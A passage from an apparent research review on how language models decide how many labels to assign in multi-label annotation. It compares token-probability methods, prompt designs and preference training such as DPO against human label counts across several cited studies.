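| SemEval | 40% | 43% | 31% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
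| GoEmotions | 50% | 58% | 79% | 70% | 77% | 78% |
| MFRC | 12% | 31% | 53% | 12% | 57% | 45% |
| Boxes | 57% | 58% | – | 52% | 58% | – |

They conclude that the ranking is unreliable but improves with model size. The larger Instruct models clearly did better on the three human datasets, but the larger base model did worse on Boxes, as did the larger fine-tuned model on MFRC. The ranking still carries some information. On SemEval, the models matched the second-placed label 31–52% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick from the ten remaining emotions.

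On SemEval, when the model did not write the second-ranked label second, that label never appeared later in 78–90% of cases, even though the model wrote at least one more label. On GoEmotions the figure was 91–99%, but that is probably not very informative, because comments with three or more emotions are rare there, so a label not written second has few later chances to appear.

The label probabilities barely indicated when a model would stop. In most settings, the second most likely label had about the same probability whether the model was about to add another label or stop. On MFRC, the base models gave it more probability when another label was coming, but on SemEval some of the larger models gave it more just before stopping.

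This may be because Ma and colleagues read the probabilities only where labels begin, whereas the choice between a comma and a closing bracket comes after the label. They did not measure c itself, so their evidence about stopping is indirect.

Their most direct evidence on label counts comes from changing the ten worked examples. Across models and datasets, the share of outputs with several labels roughly followed the share of examples with several labels. The models had apparently learned from the examples how often to add another label, so unrepresentative examples in a prompt could cause a mismatch on their own.

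### One decision at a time, or a finished list?

Ma and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models classify one label at a time instead of considering the whole set, but concentrated probabilities alone can't establish this. A model that has already chosen both joy and surprise, and will write them in alphabetical order, should also put nearly all its probability on joy at the first step and nearly all on surprise at the second. The first step's probabilities are only for which label comes first, so a label that belongs second can be near zero there and still be part of the model's answer.

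The order of the labels in the prompt affected the order in which the models wrote them. The prompts normally listed the labels alphabetically, and 96.4% of the predictions from the two smaller untuned Llama models were also in alphabetical order. When the list was reversed, 71.9% followed the reversed order. When it was shuffled, only 40.1% followed the order in the prompt. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this strong effect. It complicates their ranking test, since a label may miss second place only because it comes later in the alphabet.

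Better evidence for their interpretation comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal state. Ma and colleagues trained one probe per label to predict the model's own answers from its last-layer state at the first label. The probes did well overall but much worse on labels after the first, which might mean that the model hadn't yet determined the complete list. But the last layer prepares the next token, so information about later labels could be in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

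If the model settles the list in advance, c should be close to 0 or 1 after each label, and greedy decoding and random sampling should give similar label counts. If it instead decides after each label whether to stop, c will often be closer to one half, and the two settings can give very different counts. Anyone with access to an open model could check which account fits by recording the probabilities of the comma and the bracket.

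### Matching the shares of annotators

A model's probabilities at any one step don't show how well each label fits, so Ma and colleagues looked for better ways to extract label probabilities, a task they call distribution alignment. The target for each label is again the share of a text's annotators who chose it, without rescaling. These shares add up to the mean number of labels per annotator, so a method that matched them perfectly would also get the average label count right.

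The main measure is the L1 (Manhattan) distance between the method's probabilities and the targets, summed over all labels. Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. F1, calculated for each text and then averaged, evaluates the predicted labels. Ma and colleagues warn that giving every label the same low probability, such as 0.1, often scores well on the first two measures because most labels don't apply to most texts.

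They tested five methods that need no training, although the prompts still contained worked examples.

**Written labels.** The labels on the model's list get a probability just below 1 and all others just above 0.

**Comparison with "none"** uses only the first step. It subtracts the score for "none" from each label's score and converts the difference into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For example, if joy scores 10, surprise 6, anger 5 and "none" 3, softmax gives joy 97%. Comparison with "none" gives joy 99.9%, surprise 95% and anger 88%, so every label that scores well above "none" looks almost certain.

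The model can evaluate each label separately, using one run per label. Each prompt contains the text and one label, and the model classifies the label as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Ma and colleagues avoided "yes" and "no" because, with those answers, the model sometimes rejected a suitable label when another fitted better.

One method has the model pick the better label from every possible pair, with "none" included as a label. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from match results, turns these choices into a score for each label. The method then compares each score with that of "none". For k labels plus "none", this takes k(k + 1)/2 runs.

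**Maximum over steps.** The model writes its list as usual, and each label gets the highest probability it reached at any step. This requires no extra runs, but the software has to store the probabilities.

The results below are for the 70-billion Instruct model, on 200 texts per dataset. Lower distances and higher F1 are better.

| | Runs per GoEmotions text | GoEmotions L1 | GoEmotions F1 | MFRC L1 | MFRC F1 |
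|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written labels | 1 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Comparison with "none" | 1 | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Each label alone | 7 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| Labels in pairs | 28 | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Maximum over steps | 1 | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The method that compares labels with "none" assigns far more labels than human annotators do. Ma and colleagues chose equal numbers of texts with no label, one label and several, so the annotators probably averaged about one label per text. The L1 distance can't exceed the sum of the method's probabilities plus the sum of the human shares. If the human average was about one, a distance of 4.71 on GoEmotions means the method's probabilities added up to at least about 3.7 labels out of seven.

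Asking about each label separately removes the decision about when to stop, but a model can still apply too many labels. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this method's distance on GoEmotions was 3.21, which by the same reasoning means at least 2.2 labels per text. The pairwise method did even worse on all four measures in the table, and the number of runs it needs grows quickly with the number of labels. With the original 27 emotions, it would need 378 runs for every comment.

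Ma and colleagues highlight the method of taking the maximum over steps. Compared with using the written labels, it cut the distance by 3% on GoEmotions and 14% on MFRC, while F1 stayed the same on GoEmotions and rose slightly on MFRC. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more, with F1 on MFRC rising from 0.26 to 0.39. With the larger model, negative log-likelihood on GoEmotions improved from 24.11 to 4.04, but much of that drop comes from no longer treating every written label as nearly certain.

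If the cutoff for accepting a label is one half, using each label's maximum probability across steps can't correct a list that stops too early. A label with more than half the probability at some step is the most likely one there, so greedy decoding already writes it. The method can therefore remove weak labels from the list but never add one. A lower cutoff could add some, but only if they had a noticeable probability before the model stopped.

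Training on human labels helped far more than any of these methods:

| | GoEmotions L1 | GoEmotions F1 | MFRC L1 | MFRC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Linear probes | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, written labels | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, maximum over steps | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The much smaller BERT had the best scores throughout. It gives each label its own probability in one pass, so it doesn't have to determine when to end a list. The probes use the Llama model's state at the first label, and need only one run of the model plus a classifier for each label that takes little compute. Fine-tuning Llama took the most compute to train and came last or nearly last on every measure. Ma and colleagues print identical fine-tuning scores for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear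 which size they belong to. All three approaches need human labels to learn from, which a project that turns to a language model may not have.

### Counting the lists a model might have written

The maximum over steps depends on the one list the model happened to write. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) instead estimates how likely a label is to appear anywhere in the answer by adding up the probabilities of all possible answers that contain it.

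Suppose a model starts its list with "food" with probability 0.9 and with "service" with probability 0.1. After "food" it continues with probability 4/9, and the next label is then "service" with probability 0.9. The probability that "service" appears in the list is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 × 0.9 = 0.46. Taking the highest probability of "service" at any step would instead give 0.1 if the model stopped after "food" and 0.9 if it continued. If no label appears twice, the probabilities of appearing in the list, summed over all labels, equal the average number of labels the model produces when each choice is sampled at random. These probabilities account for the model's decision to stop, so any tendency to stop too early or too late also affects them.

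There are too many possible answers to add up, so Praharaj and Kasundra follow only the likelier continuations, up to a maximum length. With Llama Guard 3, a model that lists which safety rules a text breaks, F1 on synthetic texts rose from 0.70 for the ordinary greedy answer to 0.77. On BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, it rose from 0.42 to 0.45. The synthetic texts each broke at least two or three rules, which may favour a method that can recover labels after an early stop. Following many continuations is also slow, which Praharaj and Kasundra note could prevent real-time use.

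### Avoiding the list altogether

If the order of writing causes the problem, a model that doesn't write from left to right might avoid it. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested models that start with blanks and can fill them in any order. The prompt listed all the labels, followed by one blank per label for a yes or no. The models filled the first blank with "yes" for 99.4% of GoEmotions comments and for every article in a Reuters news collection, whatever the text was about. Kumar attributes this to the models having rarely seen long rows of blanks in training.

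Asking about each label in a separate prompt removed this effect, because every label then had the same position. Macro F1 on the Reuters articles rose from 10.9 to 38.2 out of 100, while micro F1 barely changed. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models including GPT-5 recognise emotions in images, also uses a separate question for each emotion because the order of a list might affect the answers.

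Asking about each label separately still requires a cutoff for turning probabilities into labels. One option Kumar considered sets the cutoff so that the average number of predicted labels on 200 labelled examples equals the human average. But the published results use whichever option gave the highest micro F1 on those examples, and selecting by micro F1 can favour over-labelling.

Asking about each label separately takes less computation than the number of runs suggests, because the software can process the shared part of the prompt once and reuse it. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* tested this with 24 sentiment and emotion labels. Before fine-tuning, a small model had a micro F1 of 0.45 with separate questions and 0.30 with a single JSON answer. After fine-tuning on all 24 labels, the scores were close, at 0.87 and 0.85. Separate questions were also faster on short texts, though the advantage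 shrank as texts got longer. The reference labels came from another language model. The JSON answer contained a true or false for every label, so neither format required the model to decide when to end a list, and stopping can't explain the difference in F1.

Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, propose reading all the labels from a single step. They give each label its own special token and suggest training the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply. The model then doesn't have to write the labels one after another, but the probabilities still have to add up to one, so the label count is lost, as it was when the GoEmotions shares were rescaled. The rule for choosing labels from the probabilities must therefore determine how many apply, and Dai and colleagues deliberately leave that rule out.

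### Closed models and models that reason first

Commercial models also write tokens in sequence, so their lists end in the same way. It is harder to check whether their probabilities behave like those of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, because the companies often don't reveal them. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists the same restriction. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs with reasoning switched off, but that the list was empty when the answer had to follow a fixed JSON format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the logprobs field as always empty.

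Average continuation rates can be calculated without any of this. If every item has at least one label, the share of labels followed by another is exactly 1 − 1/mean label count. The earlier estimates for the GoEmotions comments, 1.57 labels for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5, correspond to rates of 36% and 43%. Repeating the same prompt many times at a normal temperature can show how the rate varies from text to text, but not whether the model made a fresh choice after each label or had already determined the whole list before writing it.

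This distinction matters more for models that reason before answering. Such a model can go through the labels one by one in its reasoning, settle on three and then copy them into the final list. The probabilities of the listed labels and the closing bracket would be close to 100%, but they would only reflect the copying. The model would have decided how many labels to apply during its reasoning, and Ma and colleagues' method would miss those decisions because it reads the final list.

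Some evidence suggests that models settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that when models were made to answer at successive points in their reasoning, about half of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed. That fits the idea of a finished list, though a set of labels may take longer to settle than a single answer.

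Reasoning doesn't necessarily bring a model's probabilities closer to those of human annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer. On texts that divided the annotators, the reasoning models better matched the share of annotators who chose each answer in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step improved the match in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model less able to represent several defensible ones. They turned GoEmotions into three yes-or-no tasks, so their results don't measure how many labels a model applies to each text.

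Ni and colleagues' most useful finding for closed models is that asking a model what proportion of annotators would say yes gave shares closer to the human ones than sampling ten answers and counting the yeses. This was true in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen texts. Sampling was better at predicting the majority's answer. In multi-label tagging, a researcher could ask for a share for every label and add them up to get the model's estimate of the mean human label count, without access to token probabilities.

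## Feedback on a clinical system: how far prompts change the number of labels

People who use a language model as an annotator can rewrite its prompt even when the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, tested how much rewriting the prompt changes the number of labels. They used 1,441 comments from users of a clinical decision support system, software that helps with decisions about patients, in 166 South Korean hospitals.

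Two models sorted the comments into seven domains, such as technology, organisation and adopters (the people meant to use the system). Each comment got a dominant domain and, if another applied, an associated domain. Otherwise the model wrote "NONE" in the second slot, so every comment had one or two labels. One user wanted to see the screening list on a phone during rounds and said the hospital's IT team had been uncooperative. With the baseline prompt, this comment got only the technology label, which left out the complaint about the IT team.

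### Listing the domains first

Choo and Hong tried three additions to the baseline instructions. The first was a list of Korean expressions for "because", "but" and "also" that may link two domains. The second was a set of abstract patterns such as "[X] causes [Y]", and the third was an instruction to go through all seven domains before choosing. They also tried an output format called Enum-First, in which the model must list all relevant domains before naming the dominant one. The second domain on the list becomes the associated domain.

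The table gives the share of comments with only one label. Magistral Small is trained to reason before answering, and Qwen3-30B is an ordinary instruction-following model.

| | Magistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Linking expressions | 90.1% | 42.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 92.6% | 48.4% |
| Two steps | 83.8% | 25.1% |
| All three additions | 78.0% | 29.7% |
| Enum-First | 39.9% | 0.6% |
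| Enum-First, linking expressions and two steps | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Choo and Hong argue that the baseline format makes "NONE" too easy an answer for the second slot, because the model has already written the dominant domain and each token depends on the ones before it. Enum-First makes the model decide how many domains apply before it ranks them.

Besides the change in order, the Enum-First instructions tell the model to include any domain with a relevance of at least 2 out of 10, a low threshold. The two-step instructions say that "NONE" should be rare, and the abstract patterns present it as an exception. A model that follows these instructions will add second labels whether or not the comments raise a second issue. Because Choo and Hong did not test the new format with a neutral threshold, their results can't separate the effect of the order from that of the low threshold.

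### From too few labels to too many

The study's only human data on label counts come from a preliminary check of 150 comments, in which annotators found a single domain in 16.7% to 41.3% of cases. Choo and Hong don't explain the range, which probably covers different annotators. They did not measure accuracy and did not publish the models' results on these comments.

With the annotators also limited to two labels per comment, their mean label count was between 1.59 and 1.83. Qwen3 averaged 1.46 with the baseline prompt, 0.13–0.37 too few, and 2.00 with the last prompt in the table, 0.17–0.41 too many. The error changed direction but stayed about the same size. With that last prompt, Qwen3 gave a second label even to a comment that consisted only of "XAI", short for explainable AI.

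Qwen3 reached the human range without the new format. Every prompt that included the two-step instructions but kept the old format gave a single label to 23–30% of comments, well inside that range. For Magistral, no combination of instructions alone brought the single-label rate below 78%, so the new format was necessary. Its two Enum-First results, 39.9% and 19.1%, are both within the human range, although they differ on about 300 comments. The human range can show that rates of 96% and 0% are probably wrong, but it is too wide to identify the best prompt in between.

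A model can give one label to the same share of comments as people do without choosing the same comments. Suppose people give one label to 30 of 100 comments and two labels to the rest. A model that also gives one label to 30 comments, but picks them at random, will match the human number of labels on about 58 comments, fewer than the 70 matched by a model that gives every comment two labels.

The published shares also show which second labels the new format added. With the linking expressions and two-step instructions, Magistral gave a second label to 20% of comments. Organisation was the second label on about 6% of all comments and adopters on 10%. Adding Enum-First raised the share with a second label to 81%. Adopters stayed at 10%, but organisation rose to 53%, which accounts for about three quarters of the increase in second labels. Half the comments may really raise an organisational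 issue, but we can't check this without human labels for each domain.

### Example bias

Choo and Hong looked for prompts without worked examples because examples can mislead a model. Seven domains allow 42 ordered pairs of a dominant and an associated domain, which is too many to illustrate. In a pilot, examples that paired technology with organisation led the model to overuse that pair.

They then gave Magistral three sets of examples of increasing size. From the smallest set to the largest, the share of comments with one label fell only from 78.6% to 73.2%. The mix of labels changed much more. Among the comments about technology, the share coded as about the interface and features rose from 28% to 53%, while the share about the AI's accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. Without human figures for these subcategories, it isn't clear which set of examples came closest to human labeling. Examples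 changed label counts more in the study by Ma and colleagues.

Enum-First may also have example bias. The sample output that Choo and Hong print for it lists two labels, technology and organisation, the same pair that caused problems in the pilot. If the prompt included that sample, it in effect gave the models one worked example, which could explain some of the extra organisation labels. Repeating the test with a different pair in the sample, or with a single domain, would show how many.

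### Separate questions, free lists and fixed numbers

Dichotomic prompting, the method of *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, replaces the list with a yes-or-no question for each label. It raised a small untuned model's macro F1 from 0.25 to 0.36 and also raised its micro F1. The study attributes part of the gain to fewer errors in producing and reading the JSON answers, so the gain may reflect little improvement in judgement. The advantage reversed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 23 of the 24 labels and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each label. Micro F1 was then 0.18 with separate questions and 0.34 with JSON.

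The study doesn't report label counts, and they can't be calculated from F1. Asking a separate question about each label allows any count from 0 to 24. But if a model answers yes five percentage points too often on each of the 24 questions, it applies an average of 1.2 extra labels per text. In the image-tagging study by Xie and colleagues, asking separate questions led to fewer surplus labels than giving the model a full list, but did not eliminate them.

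*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) provides better evidence on the number of labels. A cognitive distortion is a habitual error of thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never get a job. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o look for ten distortions in 2,530 texts in which people describe their problems to a therapist. One prompt asked for a list of distortions with no set number, and the other asked for the dominant distortion and, if necessary, a second one. The researchers ran each prompt five times per text and kept only labels that appeared in at least four runs.

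The following figures are for GPT-4 at the lower of two temperatures. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published label totals.

| | Dominant plus optional second | Free list |
|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled "No Distortion" | 708 | 812 |
| Texts with at least one distortion | 1,728 | 1,636 |
| Total distortion labels | 2,686 | 3,606 |
| Labels per text with a distortion | 1.55 | 2.20 |

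The free list produced 34% more labels but also left more texts with no distortion label, so it widened the distribution of labels per text at both ends. The increase was uneven across labels. "All or nothing thinking" went from 103 uses to 380 and "fortune telling" from 218 to 555, while "emotional reasoning", the most common distortion, barely changed. The free list seems to bring out distortions that GPT-4 detected but rarely ranked among the top two. With GPT-4o, the total rose by only 13%. GPT-4o's labels varied more between runs, so the four-out-of-five rule removed more of them.

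Neither prompt is clearly more accurate. The human annotators followed the rule of one dominant label plus an optional second, so a free list can exceed their limit by design. The annotators also agreed with each other in only 33.7% of cases. Three experts reviewed 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed, and they preferred each source's labels about equally often. The experts had low agreement with each other (a kappa of 0.20) and did not compare the two prompts.

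Sharma and colleagues also trained a smaller classifier on each set of labels and tested it on more labels from the same source. With GPT-4's labels, the classifier's chance-corrected score was 0.35 for the two-label prompt and 0.28 for the free list. With GPT-4o's labels, the free list scored higher, at 0.32 compared with 0.23 for the two-label prompt. These scores measure how easily a classifier can learn the labels, not whether the labels are right.

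A researcher can also specify the number of labels in the prompt. In the library study, Liu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B how many subject headings to give each book, using a number predicted from the title and abstract. They also tried doubling and tripling that number.

| | Headings per book | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 14.89 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Predicted number | 3.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
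| Twice the number | 5.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Three times the number | 8.26 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The average number of headings is fairly close to the number in the instruction, and F1 is highest at the lowest count. Even at that count, about four in five headings did not match the library's records. Limiting the length of the answer has a similar effect but is cruder, because it ends the list at an arbitrary point, whatever the book is about. For a fine-tuned version of the same model, cutting the limit from 150 tokens to 50 reduced the average from 33.8 headings to 14.1, raised precision from 0.06 to 0.09 and lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.48.

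The predicted number of headings varies from book to book, but a regression trained on about 76,000 catalogued books makes that prediction, not the language model. The regression also predicted poorly. Its predictions were off by 1.1 headings on average and had a correlation of 0.37 with the real counts, so they account for about 14% of the variation between books.

### Definitions, examples and default answers

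Most evidence on what instructions should contain comes from single-choice tasks, where each answer is one category or a yes or no. These studies show how far a prompt can change the decision on a single label, and a label set consists of such decisions. However, they can't show how many labels a model gives to an item.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, a study from the California Institute of Technology, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models whether texts were toxic, hateful or offensive. Each of the five main datasets had its own definition. Their summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), explains that "you are awful at this" may be toxic in an online game but not hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a group.

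The first prompts gave the models only the name of the category. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, and 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Asking again over three turns, with more help each time, did not solve the problem.

Better prompts also made some correct answers wrong. Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt changed 11.3% of answers and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Every change in a yes-or-no task either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5 of every 100 answers went from wrong to right and about 4.8 went from right to wrong.

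The definitions had a much clearer effect on how often the models answered yes. Casanova and colleagues also tried definitions borrowed from other datasets. With the two narrow hate speech definitions, the share of positive answers was 7 and 12 percentage points below the reference, and with the broadest definitions it was 9 and 13 points above. The models' reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it was no help in spotting a bad definition. If a broad definition had the same effect on each of seven labels in a multi-label task, it would add 0.6 to 0.9 labels per item.

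A later audit seems at first to contradict this. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) swapped the definitions in three political codebooks, so that the definition of a march, for instance, might appear under the name "rally". Each text had exactly one correct category. Mistral 7B followed the new definitions on only 3–13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and gave the original label on 21–56%. Most of its other answers were a third category. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions on at most a quarter of texts.

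The two results are compatible because Casanova and colleagues changed how broad a familiar concept was, while Mishra and colleagues gave a familiar name an unrelated meaning. A definition can apparently make a model apply a familiar concept more strictly or more leniently, but it rarely replaces the concept. The audit is also a harsh test, since people, too, might hesitate to call a march a rally.

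Worked examples had more influence than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 against the new scheme was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The examples were the training texts most similar to the text being labelled, and much of their benefit came from their labels alone. On two of the datasets, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples gave 74 to 93% of the improvement Mistral got from them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under the original codebook but did not make the models better at following definitions. Under the swapped codebook, it increased the share of original labels they applied by 5 to 29 percentage points.

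Instructions can also say what to do in case of doubt. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots label Bengali social media comments by topic, by sentiment, and by whether they were hateful or sarcastic, with one answer to each of the four questions. In unclear cases, both people and models were to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No", depending on the question. The models' prompt also asked for neutral labels "where appropriate".

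The table shows the results for 500 comments. The last row counts every answer other than these defaults as a label, which gives a rough equivalent of the mean label count.

| | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic "Other" | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment "Neutral" | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |
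| Non-default answers per comment | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.43 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used the default answers far more than people did, and Claude used them far less. By the measure in the last row, the same prompt led the first three models to under-label severely and Claude to over-label by 50%. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the overuse of defaults to the instructions. That may be right for the first three models, but the study did not test a prompt without the default rule, and the rule can't explain Claude's results.

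They also state that the models missed 79% of hateful and 75% of sarcastic comments. By their own counts, however, the models labeled an average of 14 comments hateful and 13.5 sarcastic, which is 70% and 61% fewer than the humans did. These percentages compare only totals, not which comments were labeled. Claude labeled 26 comments hateful and the humans labeled 46, but the two sets could have few comments in common.

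### The average and the individual item

These results suggest that a prompt can easily shift the average number of labels but struggles to make the number vary from item to item as it does for people. The two kinds of error can be separated. If m is the model's label count for an item and h the human count, then over all items:

average of (m − h)² = (mean count gap)² + variance of (m − h)

A prompt that adds the same number of labels to every item changes only the first term. To reduce the second term, it has to add labels to the right items. If a model's counts have the same mean and vary as much as the human counts, they must correlate with the human counts above 0.5 to have a smaller squared error than always predicting the human mean.

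The evidence for the first half of the claim is strong. Changing the prompt shifted the average number of labels in every study here that measured it, sometimes severalfold. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The yes-or-no answers in the toxicity study fit it well, because the definitions changed many answers but made nearly as many worse as better. Sharma and colleagues' free list fits less well, because it added labels to some texts while leaving more texts with none. A prompt can therefore change the spread of the counts as well as their average. Neither the published totals nor Choo and Hong's data can show whether the extra labels went to texts that people would also have given more labels.

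Researchers can give the model outside information about individual items. The library regression supplied a number, though not a very accurate one. Retrieval supplies examples, and Johnston and colleagues used it to limit the choice to labels from similar past reports. Both methods need items that people have already labelled.

Newer models may need less help from prompts. The prompt comparisons above rely mostly on models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) includes GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano and compares prompts that code one variable with prompts that code many at once, but each variable takes exactly one value, so the number of labels is fixed. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, each of six people agreed more with two strong models than with the other people, but this measures agreement, not the number of labels.

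The best candidate for a counterexample is GPT-5-mini in Popchanovska and colleagues' study of AI incidents, which allowed up to five labels per record. The model's average number of labels lay between the two annotators' averages. The published overlaps also limit how far the counts can differ on individual records, because two label sets can't differ in size by more than the number of labels they don't share. GPT-5-mini and the second annotator had 247 unshared labels over 300 records, so their counts differed by at most 0.82 per record on average. The same calculation gives a maximum of 1.62 for the two annotators, although their actual difference could be smaller.

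GPT-5-mini's label counts were therefore fairly close to one person's on individual records as well as on average. But the limit was five labels and the human average was about four, so the counts had little room to vary, and a model that gave every record four labels might have come just as close.

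## Training on human preferences: what DPO can and cannot match

A prompt gives the model the same instructions for every item, which is probably why prompts shift the average label count more easily than they fix individual label sets. Training can use the label sets that people chose for each item. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce those sets. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, so the model also learns what not to write. DPO seems well suited to a model that applies too many labels, because the model's own over-labeled answers can serve as the worse ones.

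*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for tasks such as summarising and dialogue, where the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. In annotation, if people have already labelled the items, nobody has to pick, because the human label set becomes the preferred answer and the model's set, where it differs, becomes the rejected one. If people tagged a restaurant review {food} and the model tagged it {food, service}, then {food} is the preferred answer and {food, service} is the rejected one.

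### The DPO loss

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / πref(w)) − log(π(l) / πref(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole preferred answer, and πref(w) is the probability given by the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The first logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The constant β (beta) scales the difference between the two logarithms. The logistic function σ turns the scaled difference into a predicted probability that w beats l, as in the Bradley–Terry model for rating players, and −log makes the loss small when that probability is high.

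Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of {food} and halves that of {food, service}, the difference between the logarithms becomes 1.386. The loss falls to 0.223 with β = 1, but only to 0.626 with β = 0.1. With a small β, the loss can therefore fall much further as the model moves further from the reference.

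The loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the preferred answer {food} drops from 50% to 25% and the rejected answer {food, service} from 40% to 1%, the loss goes down, although all other label sets now have 74% of the probability instead of 10%. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists falling probabilities of preferred answers among DPO's known problems, along with overfitting and a tendency towards ever longer responses. The tendency towards longer responses comes from ordinary text generation, and it should reverse, towards shorter label sets, when the rejected sets are the longer ones.

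### Why "shorter" is the easy lesson

Both answers in the restaurant pair begin with "food". The probability of that label appears in both π(w) and π(l), so it cancels out of the loss, and the model learns nothing from the pair about whether "food" was right. The answers differ only after that label, where the human set has a closing bracket and the model's set has a comma, "service" and a closing bracket.

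The model can lower the loss by making the comma less likely or by making "service" less likely after the comma. If s is the probability of "service" once the model has written the comma, the push on the score for "service" is proportional to 1 − s, while the push on the comma's score relative to the bracket's is not scaled down. Ma and colleagues found that the larger Llama models gave their top label a probability close to 100% at each step. With s = 0.98, the push on the label is a fiftieth of the push on the comma, so training on the pair mostly teaches the model to stop after "food". It also makes the final bracket of the rejected answer less likely, so if the model still writes "service", it is slightly more likely to add a third label.

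An over-labelling model may need to stop earlier on average, but this lesson doesn't depend on the content of the review. If the human label set is the shorter one in 90 of 100 pairs, a model can pick the preferred set 90% of the time by always choosing the shorter one, without using the review at all. A model that learns this rule will also drop the second label from reviews that should have two.

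Some simple precautions can help keep the model from learning the shortcut of preferring shorter label sets. One is to include rejected sets that match the human set except for one swapped label, so that the two are the same size. Another is to include rejected sets that leave out a correct label. It also helps to test the trained model separately on pairs in which the human set is longer. If it does worse on those than the reference model did, it has learned the shortcut.

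Researchers can also build pairs by sampling several label sets from the model and preferring whichever is closest to the human one. Then the right set may never turn up. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, ran into this problem when training Llama 3.1 8B to write responses with a requested degree of positive or negative feeling. Ideally, the measured feeling should rise by one unit for every unit requested. After DPO, it rose by only 0.26, although the correlation between requested and measured feeling was 0.94. Even the most extreme of the sampled candidates averaged only about 0.22 on a scale that goes up to 1, so there were hardly any strong responses to prefer. Training on more extreme requests raised the slope to 0.33, and adding more candidates and more random sampling raised it to 0.40. (Kim and Khalid made the last two changes together, so their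 effects can't be separated.)

This was a writing task, but something similar could happen with label counts in annotation. A model that always samples two or three labels never produces the single-label set that DPO should prefer. Putting the human label set directly into the preference pair avoids this problem. The high correlation is also a reason for caution, because a model's label counts can rise and fall with the human counts and still vary far too little.

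### When annotators split 70 to 30

So far each item has had one human label set. Suppose instead that 70% of annotators label a text {anger} and 30% label it {anger, sadness}, an average of 1.3 labels per annotator. A model that matched them would output {anger, sadness} 30% of the time.

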